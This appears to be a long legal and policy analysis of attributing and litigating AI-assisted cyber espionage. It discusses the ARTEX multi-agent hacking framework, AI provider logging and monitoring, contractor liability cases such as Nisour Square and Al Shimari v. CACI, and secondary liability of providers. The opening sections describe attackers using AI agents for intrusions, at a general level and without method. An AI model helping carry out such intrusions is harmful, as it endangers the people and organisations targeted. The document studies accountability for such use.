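A Chinese engineer published ARTEX in the summer of 2026 as a tool for cyber defence. It is a framework that directs a team of AI agents through the stages of a hacking operation. It has no model of its own, so the user connects one. Attackers had adopted it by August. *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’* (Cox, 2026) reports that they appear to include Chinese spies and criminals who want money. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that one China-linked group used it in a campaign against hundreds of organisations.

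Investigators have traditionally learned a good deal from an attacker's tools. If only one group has a certain program, finding it on a victim's computer is strong evidence against that group. The effect on the odds is

odds after finding the tool = odds before × (share of the suspect's attacks that use it / share of other attackers' attacks that use it).

Suppose a state's hackers use a private program in 20 per cent of their attacks, and it appears in only 0.1 per cent of everyone else's. Finding it multiplies the odds that they were responsible by 200. If they and everyone else use ARTEX in 20 per cent of their attacks, the multiplier is 1, so finding it gives investigators no evidence of who was responsible, unlike the Iranian serial numbers on the mines in the Persian Gulf.

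The language of the tool's interface is also weak evidence of who was behind an operation. ARTEX originally had a Chinese interface, but ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026) reports that other developers have published versions in other languages. The skill an intrusion required has become weaker evidence too. A difficult intrusion used to narrow the list of suspects because few groups could carry one out. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told ABC News that these tools have "democratized hacking", so a person with little training can now attempt work that once needed a capable team.

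The author, who uses the name Autumn-27, removed the code from GitHub in October. In a public statement, the author denied any connection with the attacks, said malicious use was "entirely counter to my original intent", and promised to stop updating the tool. Sincere or not, the statement had little practical effect. Cox spoke to several people still distributing copies. The author's nationality is poor evidence of who used the tool.

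On 4 December 2026 the *New York Times* reported that China-linked hackers using ARTEX were probably behind several breaches of American government networks. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) reports that officials were quite confident such hackers had entered an intelligence analysis system used by the CIA and other agencies. That system was unclassified, although some headlines suggested otherwise. Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026) adds that the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department were also likely victims, and that the significance of the breaches was unclear.

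These reports identify a probable tool and a probable state, but no operator or firm. "China-linked" could describe an intelligence officer, a contractor like i-Soon or a freelancer hoping to sell what he finds. The officials must have relied on something besides the use of ARTEX, since criminals use it too. Part of the public evidence comes from SpyCloud, a Texas security firm that studied a server the hackers appeared to have rented. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* reports that Reuters could not verify the *Times* report and that China has historically denied accusations of cyber espionage.

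ARTEX leaves investigators one opportunity when a user connects it to a hosted model, because the agents' requests then go to that model's provider. Unless a relay hides the customer, the provider might be able to identify an account that the victim could not have traced from the tool.

### Proposals for better proof

The FBI's first warrant in the QTFY case came more than a year after the attempts on NASA. An AI provider that deleted its logs after a month would have had none from that period to hand over. But keeping every customer's requests for years would create an enormous store of private material. A sensible compromise would be to keep the full text of requests only for accounts that monitoring has flagged, and just log-in and payment records for everyone else. Providers could also deposit a digital fingerprint of each saved log with an outside body, so that a court could detect later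 changes. The monitoring would still miss some accounts, and the text of their requests would have been deleted by the time a victim complained.

**Reporting serious misuse.** In the worked case, the provider warned only the reseller in the second month. If the law had required it to notify the authorities and the likely victims then, the journalists would have had three more months to save evidence and change their passwords. The drawback of such a duty is that it might drive contractors to open-weight models or to providers in countries without one, though contractors who want secrecy already have reasons to go there. To limit worthless reports, the duty should apply only when there is evidence of a specific target or an actual intrusion.

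In 2017 Microsoft proposed an independent international organisation to determine who was behind cyberattacks, and researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, suggested a consortium of experts without government members. The nearest working model is the team at the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that investigates who used such weapons in Syria. In 2020 it concluded that Syria's air force had carried out three attacks, a finding that Syria and Russia rejected. Hostile governments would also reject the findings of a cyber body, and intelligence agencies would rarely give it their best sources.

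A more modest body could still help by having experts examine a provider's logs in confidence and publish an opinion on whether they support the provider's claims. That would have answered much of the criticism of Anthropic's report without exposing customers' data. The experts could confirm what the user accounts had done and, if the evidence was insufficient, leave open whether they were linked to a state.

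**Common standards of evidence.** Governments and companies could agree to report the tool, operator, firm and state separately, with a level of confidence for each and the main alternative explanations. This would take few resources and make it harder to rely on vague phrases like "China-linked". The usual objection is that publishing detailed evidence helps hackers avoid the same mistakes. After the QTFY affidavit, for example, a careful contractor will presumably stop sharing recovery addresses between accounts. Giving the expert body the details in a confidential annex would reduce this problem, but governments that want to persuade the public will always have to disclose some evidence.

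The I-Soon and QTFY cases suggest that human sources will remain important whatever regulators do. Angry employees leak files, managers register domains in their own names, and someone has to pay for the work. AI may reduce the number of people who can expose an operation, since a firm that needs ten employees instead of a hundred has fewer potential whistleblowers, but the firm still has to communicate with its client.

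### Evidence that would settle the worked case

| Finding | Most useful evidence | Who has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool | Deceptive messages in the provider's logs that match those the journalists received | Provider and journalists |
| Operator | Log-in records and work computers that show which employees sent the requests | Contractor, perhaps the reseller |
| Firm | The customer number, matched to the contractor's name and payments | Provider and reseller |
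| State | The official's message with the twelve names, the weekly extracts, the payments and any later requests | Ministry and contractor |

State E could trace the messages to the firm's account without State A's help. The journalists would give the provider their messages, the provider would search its logs for the same text, and the reseller would match the customer number to a name. States C and D would probably have to order the companies to cooperate. State E would then know that an account belonging to a firm of retired State A officers had produced the messages. It could not yet rule out that someone had stolen the account, or show who had hired the firm.

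The arrests are the best public evidence of a link to the ministry. If prosecutors in State A quote the stolen mail in court, they will show that the state has it. State A could reply that the contractor offered the material unasked, as i-Soon allegedly did with the emails from the New York State Assembly. The arrests and the founders' careers might be enough for an intelligence agency to call State A's involvement likely. The ICJ might well find them suggestive but not conclusive, as it did with the Iranian mines.

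The contractor's files could settle the matter. They should contain the dated extracts and payments that State E's argument about an instruction depends on, and perhaps a request for more extracts from a particular account. The police in State B could seize the files if their government allowed it. Otherwise, State E would need one of the firm's thirty employees to leak them.

If the contractor had used a relay, the provider could match the messages only to a pooled account, and State E would need the relay operator's records to trace them further. With an open-weight model, State E would have to start from the servers that sent the messages and the accounts that paid for them, much as the FBI started from an attack on NASA.

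## Suing and prosecuting the contractor

Once investigators have identified a contractor, its victims can sue it and prosecutors can charge its staff. Neither has to prove that the contractor's acts count as the acts of a state, so the journalists in the worked case might win even if State E could not. American courts have a lot of experience with such cases because the United States hired so many contractors for its wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. One case from Iraq took 13 years and ended with presidential pardons for four guards. Another took 18 years and ended with an order to dismiss a lawsuit in which three former prisoners had won $42 million.

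### Nisour Square

On 16 September 2007 a car bomb exploded in Baghdad near an American diplomat whom Blackwater was guarding for the State Department. The D.C. Circuit's appeal ruling in *United States v. Slatten* (2017) describes what followed. A Blackwater support team had orders to meet the diplomat's guards at a checkpoint, but its leader took its four armoured vehicles to Nisour Square, a traffic circle, where the team stopped traffic. A few minutes later someone shot the driver of a white Kia in the forehead. Two Iraqi policemen signalled to the convoy to stop shooting, but when the car rolled forward the guards fired on it heavily and set it alight with grenades. They then shot people who were taking cover or trying to escape. One guard radioed that the team was under fire, but others could see no threat.

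The guards killed or wounded at least 31 civilians. American prosecutors counted 14 dead, while news reports such as Democracy Now!'s *Iraq Revokes U.S.-Imposed Contractor Immunity* (2007) gave 17.

Iraqi courts could not try the guards. In June 2004, just before it handed over power, the American-led occupation authority had given contractors immunity from Iraqi legal process for acts performed under their contracts. According to the text quoted in The Nation's *Order 17*, a certificate from the contractor's home government was conclusive evidence that an act fell under the contract. The United States could therefore keep its contractors out of Iraqi courts by issuing such a certificate. Iraq's cabinet moved to end the immunity in October 2007, after the shootings.

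It was also doubtful whether American courts could try them. Most American criminal laws don't apply abroad, and by 1960 the Supreme Court had ended peacetime military trials of civilians overseas. Congress partly closed the gap in 2000 with the Military Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Act, which covered the Defense Department's employees and contractors. After the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison, where some contractors worked under an Interior Department contract, Congress extended the act to other agencies' contractors, but only "to the extent" that their employment relates to supporting the Defense Department's mission overseas. Two months before the shootings, the Congressional Research Service (2007) warned that some contractors in Iraq might still be outside the jurisdiction of any American court.

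Blackwater's guards argued that they protected diplomats, which by law is the State Department's job. The D.C. Circuit answered that by 2007 the military's mission in Iraq included rebuilding the country, which the diplomats were also working on. Blackwater had also taken over escort duties from army platoons, which freed soldiers for other work. The guards' employment therefore related to the military mission, even if the shooting did not support it. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in 2018.

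This reasoning would be much less useful against a deniable contractor. The act covers subcontractors "at any tier", so a long chain of companies does not by itself prevent prosecution, but prosecutors must still prove that the chain leads to a federal agency and relates to a military mission. A firm that secretly runs influence operations for a civilian agency in peacetime might fall outside the act, though other American laws could apply.

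An inquiry by the client, the State Department, nearly ruined the prosecution. The department had required the guards to give statements right after the shootings, and prosecutors may not use compelled statements against the people who made them. A judge dismissed the charges in 2009 because some witnesses had relied on those statements. An appeals court revived the case two years later, and a new team of prosecutors started again. By then the time limit for charging one guard, Nicholas Slatten, with manslaughter had passed, so they charged him with murder.

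A jury convicted all four men in October 2014. In 2017 the appeals court ordered a new trial for Slatten, because the jury had not heard a colleague's statement that he, not Slatten, had fired first. It also found the other men's mandatory 30-year sentences unconstitutionally harsh. A later jury convicted Slatten again, and he received a life sentence in August 2019. The others received new sentences ranging from about 12 and a half to 15 years, according to the Justice Department's *Former Blackwater Employee RE-Sentenced for Fatal 2007 Shooting at Nisur Square* (2019).

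President Trump pardoned all four on 22 December 2020. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2020) cited their military service and support from members of Congress, and said the lead Iraqi investigator might have had ties to insurgents. The victims had no right to a say in the decision and, as the Justice Department's *Presidential Pardons* explains, no way to appeal it.

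The United States deserves some credit for prosecuting its own contractors and for persisting through years of setbacks. But the same government hired the men, shielded them from the local courts, tried them and released them. A client that wanted deniability could have shielded them and never brought them to trial.

### Eighteen years of Al Shimari v. CACI

Between October and December 2003, interrogators from the Virginia company CACI and American soldiers abused prisoners at Abu Ghraib. The abuse included sexual assault, dog attacks and long periods in painful positions. Several former prisoners sued CACI in 2008, and three of them, a school principal, a fruit vendor and a journalist, eventually won.

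The Abu Ghraib plaintiffs began with 20 claims, some under ordinary American tort law and others under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over certain violations of international law. Just Security's *Fourth Circuit Affirms $42 Million Jury Verdict in Abu Ghraib Case* describes how 16 years of litigation reduced these to two under the 1789 law, for conspiracy to commit torture and conspiracy to commit cruel, inhuman and degrading treatment. The case went to the appeals court five times before a jury decided it. The Supreme Court kept narrowing the statute, and the judges had to consider after each ruling whether the claims survived.

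A first jury could not agree in April 2024. That November a second jury awarded each of the three men $3 million in compensation and $11 million in punitive damages, or $42 million altogether. The Fourth Circuit upheld the verdict by two votes to one on 12 March 2026. In June the Supreme Court held in *Cisco v. Doe* that courts may not create new claims under the Alien Tort Statute for modern human rights violations. The plaintiffs responded that torture resembled piracy, one of the few wrongs for which the statute might still allow a claim. On 28 August the same three Fourth Circuit judges ordered the trial court to dismiss the case (*Al Shimari v. CACI Premier Technology*, 2026).

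CACI won because the claim no longer existed, not because a court accepted any of its defences, all of which had failed in March. The August ruling vacated the March opinion, so the March findings on those defences no longer bind any court, but they show how judges approached the defences after a full trial. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the men may in principle bring a different claim, but after 23 years they would probably be too late.

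### What a contractor has to show

The oldest of the main defences comes from *Yearsley*, a 1940 case about a company that built dikes in the Missouri River for the government and washed away almost 100 acres of a family's farm. The court held that the company was not liable. To use this defence, a contractor must show that the government had the power to authorise the work and did so, and that the contractor stayed within the government's instructions.

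Lawyers often call this defence derivative sovereign immunity, but it does not give a contractor the government's own immunity from lawsuits. In *GEO Group v. Menocal*, decided on 25 February 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court held that *Yearsley* protects only lawful conduct and is therefore a defence to liability, not a right to avoid trial. GEO runs an immigration detention centre in Colorado. Detainees there sued over a rule that made them clean common areas without pay or face up to 72 hours in solitary confinement, and over a work programme that paid a dollar a day. The trial judge found that GEO's contract did not instruct it to adopt either policy, and GEO tried to appeal immediately. After the Supreme Court's ruling, a contractor that loses on this defence before trial must usually wait until the case is over to appeal. That should shorten some cases, though Menocal first sued in 2014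 and still had no trial when the Court ruled.

In *Boyle* (1988), a case about equipment design, a Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed, and his father blamed an escape hatch that opened outwards. The government had ordered a hatch that opened that way. A manufacturer can avoid liability for a design if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned the government of the dangers. This defence generally doesn't apply to a stock product, or to a feature the specifications don't cover. For example, the Court said that if the government specifies only an air conditioner's cooling capacity, the maker can meet that requirement and still include any safety device state law requires.

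Until April 2026, contractors in war zones had a much broader defence. Judge Silberman's majority opinion in *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), another case about Abu Ghraib, barred Iraqi prisoners' tort claims against two contractors. A company had to show only that it was integrated into combat activities over which the military kept command. The defence applied even if the military had not ordered the abuse or the company had broken military instructions. The appeals court that later heard *Al Shimari* adopted the same rule for state-law claims in 2014, but held in March 2026 that it did not bar claims under the Alien Tort Statute.

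The U.S. Supreme Court ended that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). Fluor ran logistics at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, where the army required contractors to hire Afghans whenever possible. A subcontractor hired Ahmad Nayeb, whom the military had cleared despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban. Nayeb checked out tools he didn't need and built a bomb on the base. Fluor was supposed to keep him in constant view away from his work site, but on the day of the attack he moved around unsupervised for nearly an hour. The explosion killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had stopped to question Nayeb. The army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's lax supervision.

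A lower court had barred Hencely's suit because Fluor worked under military command in a war. The Supreme Court held that state law is overridden only when the contractor's conduct can reasonably be treated as the military's own decision, and the army had never told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised. Hencely can now pursue his claim, but he has not yet proved it at trial.

In dissent, Justice Samuel Alito predicted that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military for letting Nayeb onto the base. Its lawyers could then demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders. He is probably right about Fluor's tactics, since its best remaining defence is to blame its client. But the lower court's rule would have protected a company even when the army said the company had disobeyed, which gave contractors less reason to follow instructions. According to the Congressional Research Service's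 *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026), the decision also displaces similar tests in other appeals courts, but Congress could restore the protection by law.

A contractor can still invoke the political question doctrine, which keeps courts from reviewing decisions that the Constitution leaves to the president or Congress. It has to show that judging its conduct would require judging such a military decision. CACI tried this, and the appeals court replied in March that judges can decide whether military conduct was lawful, even if they may be unable to decide whether it was reasonable. CACI also argued that its interrogators had become "borrowed servants" of the army. According to an analysis published by Chambers, the judges pointed to a CACI manager at the prison who monitored interrogations and reported to headquarters daily.

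The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, so a contractor usually needs its client's help to benefit from it. If the government withholds secret evidence, the contractor can argue that it can't defend itself fairly without that evidence. CACI's argument failed because the trial had already taken place without revealing any secrets, and the company had been able to contest the main allegations.

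### Does deniability make a contractor easier to sue?

A contractor is safest when it can produce an order for the exact act that caused the harm. After *Hencely* and *GEO Group*, working for the government in general is not enough. A client that wants to disown an operation avoids putting such orders in writing, which leaves its contractor with a weak defence. A contractor that does have a written order can use it only by exposing the client, and that disclosure could also give a victim state the evidence of an instruction it needs for legal attribution.

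Even a clear order protects a contractor only if the government had the power to give it. In 1804 the Supreme Court made a navy captain pay for seizing a Danish ship under orders that went beyond what Congress had allowed. CACI never argued that the government had authorised the specific abuse at Abu Ghraib, and that argument would have been difficult to make because the government could not lawfully authorise torture.

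The state secrets privilege is the main exception, because it can protect a secret contractor without an order or an admission. In 2010 a federal appeals court voted six to five to dismiss a suit against Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary. Five men said the company had planned flights on which the CIA sent them abroad to be tortured. The government intervened and persuaded the court that the case would risk exposing secrets, without having to confirm that Jeppesen had worked for the CIA. A deniable contractor may therefore be better protected than Fluor if its client is willing to intervene.

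Otherwise, the deniable contractor is easier to beat in court but harder to bring there. A victim can estimate what a lawsuit is worth by multiplying the damages by the chances of identifying the contractor, winning and collecting. Suppose the damages are $1 million. Against a well-known military contractor, the victim might have a 100 per cent chance of identifying it, a 30 per cent chance of winning and a 90 per cent chance of collecting:

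$1,000,000 × 1.00 × 0.30 × 0.90 = $270,000.

Against a deniable contractor with a poor defence, the chances might be 25, 80 and 30 per cent:

$1,000,000 × 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.30 = $60,000.

These percentages are invented, but they show why better law may achieve little. If the deniable contractor had no defence, the second figure would rise only to $75,000. Legal costs could exceed that long before a trial. CACI was still in business 18 years after the prisoners sued it and could probably have paid, but a firm of thirty people can close within weeks and reopen under another name.

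However, fear of exposure could help a victim collect. A ministry that doesn't want its contractor to disclose the order may quietly pay for a settlement. The victim would get some money, but the public might never learn who ordered the operation.

The usual American defences also protect only contractors of the United States government. NSO Group, the Israeli spyware maker, claimed immunity in an American court because it had acted for foreign states. An appeals court rejected the claim in 2021, holding that a private company that is not itself part of a foreign state cannot claim foreign sovereign immunity.

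### Courts outside the United States

Universal jurisdiction lets some countries prosecute the gravest crimes wherever they happened. In March 2025 a court in Helsinki sentenced Voislav Torden, a commander of a Russian paramilitary unit linked to Wagner, to life in prison for war crimes in Ukraine in 2014. Finnish authorities had arrested him at Helsinki airport. Russia had no say in the prosecution and could not pardon him, which is a large advantage over the Nisour Square case. But such trials usually depend on the suspect travelling to a country that will arrest him, and universal jurisdiction generally covers crimes such as torture and war crimes, not breaking into email.

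Civil claims in Europe suit a hacking victim better. Under European Union rules, people can generally sue a company in the member state where it has its seat, even over harm that occurred elsewhere, and courts in the other member states will normally enforce the judgment. Claimants can rely on ordinary tort law, so they don't need anything like the Alien Tort Statute. They still need a defendant based in Europe or harm that occurred there.

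Victims may sometimes be able to sue the client as well. In August 2022 a High Court judge in London allowed Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in Britain, to sue Saudi Arabia over spyware on his phones. British law gives foreign states immunity from most lawsuits, but not from those over personal injury caused by an act in Britain. Al-Masarir said the hacking had caused him psychiatric harm. A claim like this names the government as defendant, whichever firm did the work. Collecting damages is difficult, though, because much of a foreign state's property is separately immune from seizure.

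### Who could sue in the worked case

| Who brings the case | Where, and for what | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The nine journalists whose accounts the contractor entered | State E or State B, against the contractor, for unlawful access and misuse of private information | Linking the break-ins to the firm |
| Their email company | State B, or wherever its servers are, for intrusion into its systems | It may not want a dispute with a government's contractor |
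| The two people arrested in State A | State B, against the contractor, for helping to cause their detention | Proving that the stolen mail led to the arrests, perhaps from prison |
| Prosecutors in State E or State B | Their own courts, against the staff, for computer crime | State E needs State B to hand over suspects |
| The journalists, against State A | State E, for any injury the hacking caused | State immunity, unless State E makes an exception like Britain's |

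The email company may be the strongest plaintiff. It has its own records of the break-ins, can afford lawyers, and could sue in its own right without putting a journalist's private messages before the court. The three journalists whose accounts the contractor failed to enter could sue over the deceptive messages, but they would probably recover little.

Even if States B and E had the same defences as the United States, those defences would not help the contractor much. A *Yearsley* defence would fail because the contract required the firm to obey the law, and because State A had no power to authorise a break-in in State E. *Boyle* does not apply because the firm didn't build equipment to the ministry's specifications. The combat defence fails too, since the two states are at peace. Judges in State E would have little reason to treat State A's spying as a political decision beyond their review,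 and State A's secrecy laws would not bind them. State B might be more cautious, and it could assert its own privilege if its intelligence service had worked with the contractor.

The firm's directors are in one respect a better target than Blackwater's guards were, because State A can pardon people only for offences under its own law, so a conviction in State B or State E would stand. The founders could avoid prison by returning to State A before being arrested, but they would then have to run the firm from there, where its connection to the ministry would be harder to hide.

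If the journalists win damages, they should first try to collect from the income of the ordinary commercial work that made the contractor look respectable. That income would be the easiest of the contractor's assets to seize, because a court in State B could probably order its corporate clients to pay the journalists what they owe the contractor.

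## Liability of developers and resellers

A firm of thirty people may be unable to pay everyone it has harmed. The reseller and the provider probably have more money and are easier to find, so the journalists in the worked case would have good reason to sue them too, but neither company broke into anyone's email. American courts have recently decided two large cases about surveillance technology. Cisco, which allegedly built a system for the Chinese security services, won its case, and the spyware maker NSO Group lost. The reasons for these outcomes had little to do with which company behaved worse.

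### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government has suppressed since 1999, sued Cisco in 2011. Justice Sonia Sotomayor sets out their allegations in her dissent in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court case. The Communist Party wanted a national surveillance system, the Golden Shield, to find Falun Gong's followers by their internet use, but Chinese engineers could not yet build one. Cisco allegedly campaigned for the contract, pledged in internal files to fulfill the system's repressive purpose, and advertised its products at Chinese trade shows as useful for the crackdown. Engineers in California then designed the system and kept extending it. The plaintiffs say officials used it to find and torture people, and used information about their families to make them renounce their beliefs.

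No trial has tested these allegations, but they describe a supplier very close to its client, whereas the provider in the worked case doesn't even know that a ministry is involved.

A person can sue in an American court only if the law gives her a right to bring that kind of claim, called a cause of action. The plaintiffs relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, as the Abu Ghraib prisoners had. It lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims but creates none itself. In 2004 the Supreme Court left judges a narrow power to create new claims, and on 23 June 2026 it took that power away by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett reasoned that such lawsuits nearly always affect foreign policy and that Congress should decide who may sue. Congress had already done so for torture in the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. Barrett concluded that if judges can't create a claim against the torturers,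 there can be no claim against a company for helping them.

One plaintiff, an American citizen, had also sued two Cisco executives under the 1991 act, which covers anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett read this to mean someone who causes the torture, perhaps by ordering it, but not someone who merely helps. Eight of the nine justices agreed with that result. Batt (2026), in *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse*, particularly regrets the loss of the threat of personal liability, because it may have influenced the people who sign contracts.

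Sotomayor thought the company's foreign policy argument was weak. Congress and several administrations had publicly condemned the persecution of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit, though it had objected to an earlier one against Chinese officials. She is persuasive about this lawsuit. But the majority's rule leaves the creation of new claims to Congress whatever the facts, so it doesn't depend on how China reacts.

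David Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues who joined a brief for the plaintiffs, criticised the ruling in *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The title overstates the ruling, because the Court did not hold that a company may help a government torture people, and victims have other laws to try.

Arnold & Porter's *The End of the ATS Road* (2026) mentions federal laws on torture, terrorism and trafficking, as well as state and foreign law. Those federal laws do not cover reading a journalist's email. Foreign law is more promising. In 2024 a Florida jury held the banana company Chiquita liable under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives. EarthRights, which brings such cases, also points to a verdict against the bank BNP Paribas. A New York jury applied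 Swiss law and awarded three Sudanese refugees more than $20 million over the bank's services to Sudan's former government.

The case against Cisco isn't quite over either. The plaintiffs also sued for assault, battery and false imprisonment under state law, and they now argue that federal courts can hear those claims. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II* reports that both sides filed briefs on 2 September. Its author joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. If the plaintiffs win this argument, they will still have to prove that Cisco is responsible for what Chinese officials did.

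### WhatsApp v. NSO

In October 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO for using its servers to attack about 1,400 phones. NSO had reverse-engineered WhatsApp's software and built a modified version that could install the Pegasus spyware. Whenever WhatsApp blocked one method, NSO designed another. In December 2024, Judge Phyllis Hamilton ruled that NSO had broken federal and California computer crime laws and its contract with WhatsApp. The Supreme Court had already declined to review a ruling that rejected NSO's claim of immunity, according to MediaPost's *Spyware Company NSO Unlawfully Hacked WhatsApp, Judge Rules*.

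In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation against NSO and $167,254,000 in punitive damages, more than 376 times as much. That October, Judge Hamilton limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation, or $4,002,471. According to Courthouse News, she said she lacked a sufficient basis to find NSO's behaviour "particularly egregious". The final judgment was $4,447,190, according to Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025).

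The jury did not hear who the targets were or what they did for a living, because Hamilton had excluded that evidence. The compensation covered WhatsApp's own losses and included nothing for the people whose phones NSO's customers had read.

The injunction probably matters more to NSO than the money, since NSO had argued that such an order would threaten its entire business. Judge Hamilton's *Order re Motion for Permanent Injunction, Motion for Remittitur or New Trial* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) bars NSO from WhatsApp and requires it to delete the code it built from WhatsApp's software. The injunction does not bind the foreign governments that use Pegasus, because WhatsApp had not sued them. In December 2025, Hamilton refused to suspend the injunction. NSO's appeal was still before the Ninth Circuit in May 2026, when CPJ (2026), a group that defends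 journalists, joined a brief against the company.

WhatsApp has found the injunction hard to enforce. In June 2026 it asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt, because a Meta investigator had found 23 new accounts with signs of NSO testing. WhatsApp withheld details of how he had found them, so that spyware makers couldn't learn to avoid detection. Hamilton refused the request in October and called the company's decision to limit its evidence "a calculated risk" (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). An AI provider that sues a relay would face the same choice between proving its case and protecting its monitoring. The confidential expert review suggested earlier for providers' logs would reduce this problem.

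### Why WhatsApp's claim worked

WhatsApp sued NSO under the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which lets "any person who suffers damage or loss" from a violation sue, so no judge had to create a claim. Because the suit concerned NSO's own conduct, WhatsApp did not have to prove that a foreign government had tortured anyone or that NSO had knowingly helped.

Location also mattered, and Hamilton relied partly on evidence that NSO's code had passed through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019 in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Motions for Summary Judgment, Motion for Sanctions* (2024). She contrasted the case with lawsuits by people whom NSO's customers had allegedly spied on. Other judges had dismissed claims by a Dutch citizen living in the Caribbean, journalists in El Salvador and an Egyptian woman, mainly because the plaintiffs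 or the events were foreign. An appeals court revived the Salvadoran journalists' case in 2025, but WhatsApp has still had much more success in court than the individual plaintiffs.

An AI provider could be the plaintiff or the defendant in such a case. If a relay breaks the provider's terms, the provider can sue over the misuse of its service, as WhatsApp did. If journalists sue the provider, it is in Cisco's position, with the important difference that it sold a general product rather than one tailored to a police force.

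In the worked case, the email company could bring a claim like WhatsApp's against the contractor. It would struggle to bring one against the provider, because the model wrote deceptive messages but the contractor's own tools entered the accounts. The claim against the provider would be stronger if the provider hosted an AI agent that logged in to the accounts from the provider's computers. However, computer crime laws usually require intentional access, and it would normally be the customer who intended it.

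### Helping with someone else's wrong

Journalists who want damages from the provider therefore need a theory of secondary liability, under which one party is liable for helping another commit a wrong. They must usually show that someone else committed a wrong, that the provider knew of the wrong and its own part in it, and that the provider helped substantially. Some laws require purpose instead of knowledge, so the provider must have wanted the wrong to succeed.

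American courts often start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983) when deciding whether someone is liable for helping a wrongdoer. Linda Hamilton lived with a burglar, Bernard Welch, and for years kept the accounts and wrote the letters for his sales of stolen goods. Welch killed a doctor who surprised him during a burglary. The court held Hamilton liable for the death, although she had not planned it or been there, because she had knowingly helped run the stolen-goods business that led to it.

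The Supreme Court applied this reasoning to technology companies in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman from the Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub, and one victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for letting the group recruit and raise money on their platforms. Although the companies knew in general that the group did this, all nine justices rejected the claim. The platforms had treated the Islamic State like any other user, their automatic recommendations worked the same way for everyone, and nothing connected them to this attack. Failing to remove a user does not normally count as help. The Court weighed knowledge and assistance together, so the more directly a defendant helps, the less proof of its knowledge a court may require. It also left room for liability when a company provides an ordinary service in an unusual way or sells something exceptionally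 dangerous.

Two later rulings concern facts closer to an AI supply chain. In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico sued American gun makers that sell to wholesalers, who sell to shops, some of which sell to people buying for drug cartels. Mexico argued that the makers knew this and should have controlled their distributors better. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not shown that the makers helped any particular shop they knew was breaking the law. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), record companies had sent the internet provider Cox more than 160,000 notices about customers who shared pirated music. The Court held that Cox's continuing to serve people it knew were likely to infringe copyright was not enough to make it liable. The record companies would have had to show that Cox encouraged the piracy or offered a service tailored to it.

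*Cox* interprets copyright law, and its rule need not apply to hacking. But together these cases make it hard to hold a general AI provider liable in the United States for what a reseller's customer does. A provider takes more risk when it trains a special model for one customer or sends engineers to improve its results. The most capable hacking models might also count as exceptionally dangerous products. The plaintiffs suing Cisco lost because they had no cause of action, although their allegations would probably have satisfied the test in *Cox*, since the company allegedly built the system for the crackdown.

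### What a warning changes

Any provider knows that a few of its customers will misuse its model, but under *Taamneh* that general knowledge does very little to establish liability. In the second month of the worked case, the provider also knows that one numbered account has sent suspicious requests. Once the provider warns the reseller, the reseller can match the account to a named firm, which soon gives it an unsupported excuse. By the time a journalist complains in the fifth month, the provider can compare the deceptive messages with its logs. If it had kept the account open after that, it could no longer have claimed to know of misuse only in general terms.

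The provider would not have received the second month's alert if it had never monitored the account. A company could therefore conclude that it is safer not to monitor accounts. Ministries have a similar incentive, described earlier, because they can reduce their responsibility by giving their contractors vague instructions.

When liability depends on knowledge, providers have a real but limited incentive not to monitor. American courts treat a company as knowing something if it believes that thing is probably true and takes active steps to avoid confirming it. Failing to monitor does not by itself meet that test. Under a negligence rule, however, a company is judged by what a reasonable company would have found out, so a provider that never monitors may be worse off than one that does.

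Judges should also be careful not to treat every automated flag as knowledge. In the earlier screening example, an automated check flagged about 57 accounts for every real front, so a single flag is very weak evidence. Treating each one as knowledge would push a provider to suspend dozens of honest customers or turn the check off. Knowledge should count from the time somebody has read the requests or has had a fair chance to. Under Article 7 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, online intermediaries do not lose their protection from liability merely because they look for illegal content in good faith. It is unclear how far that protection covers AI models, but lawmakers could adopt the same principle for them, while leaving a provider liable if it confirms an attack and does nothing.

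### European rules on who counts as the provider

The EU's AI Act deals with resale more directly than American law does. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used to select job applicants or assess visa applications, and fall mainly on the system's provider. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider if it does one of three things:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
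- substantially modifies such a system, which remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

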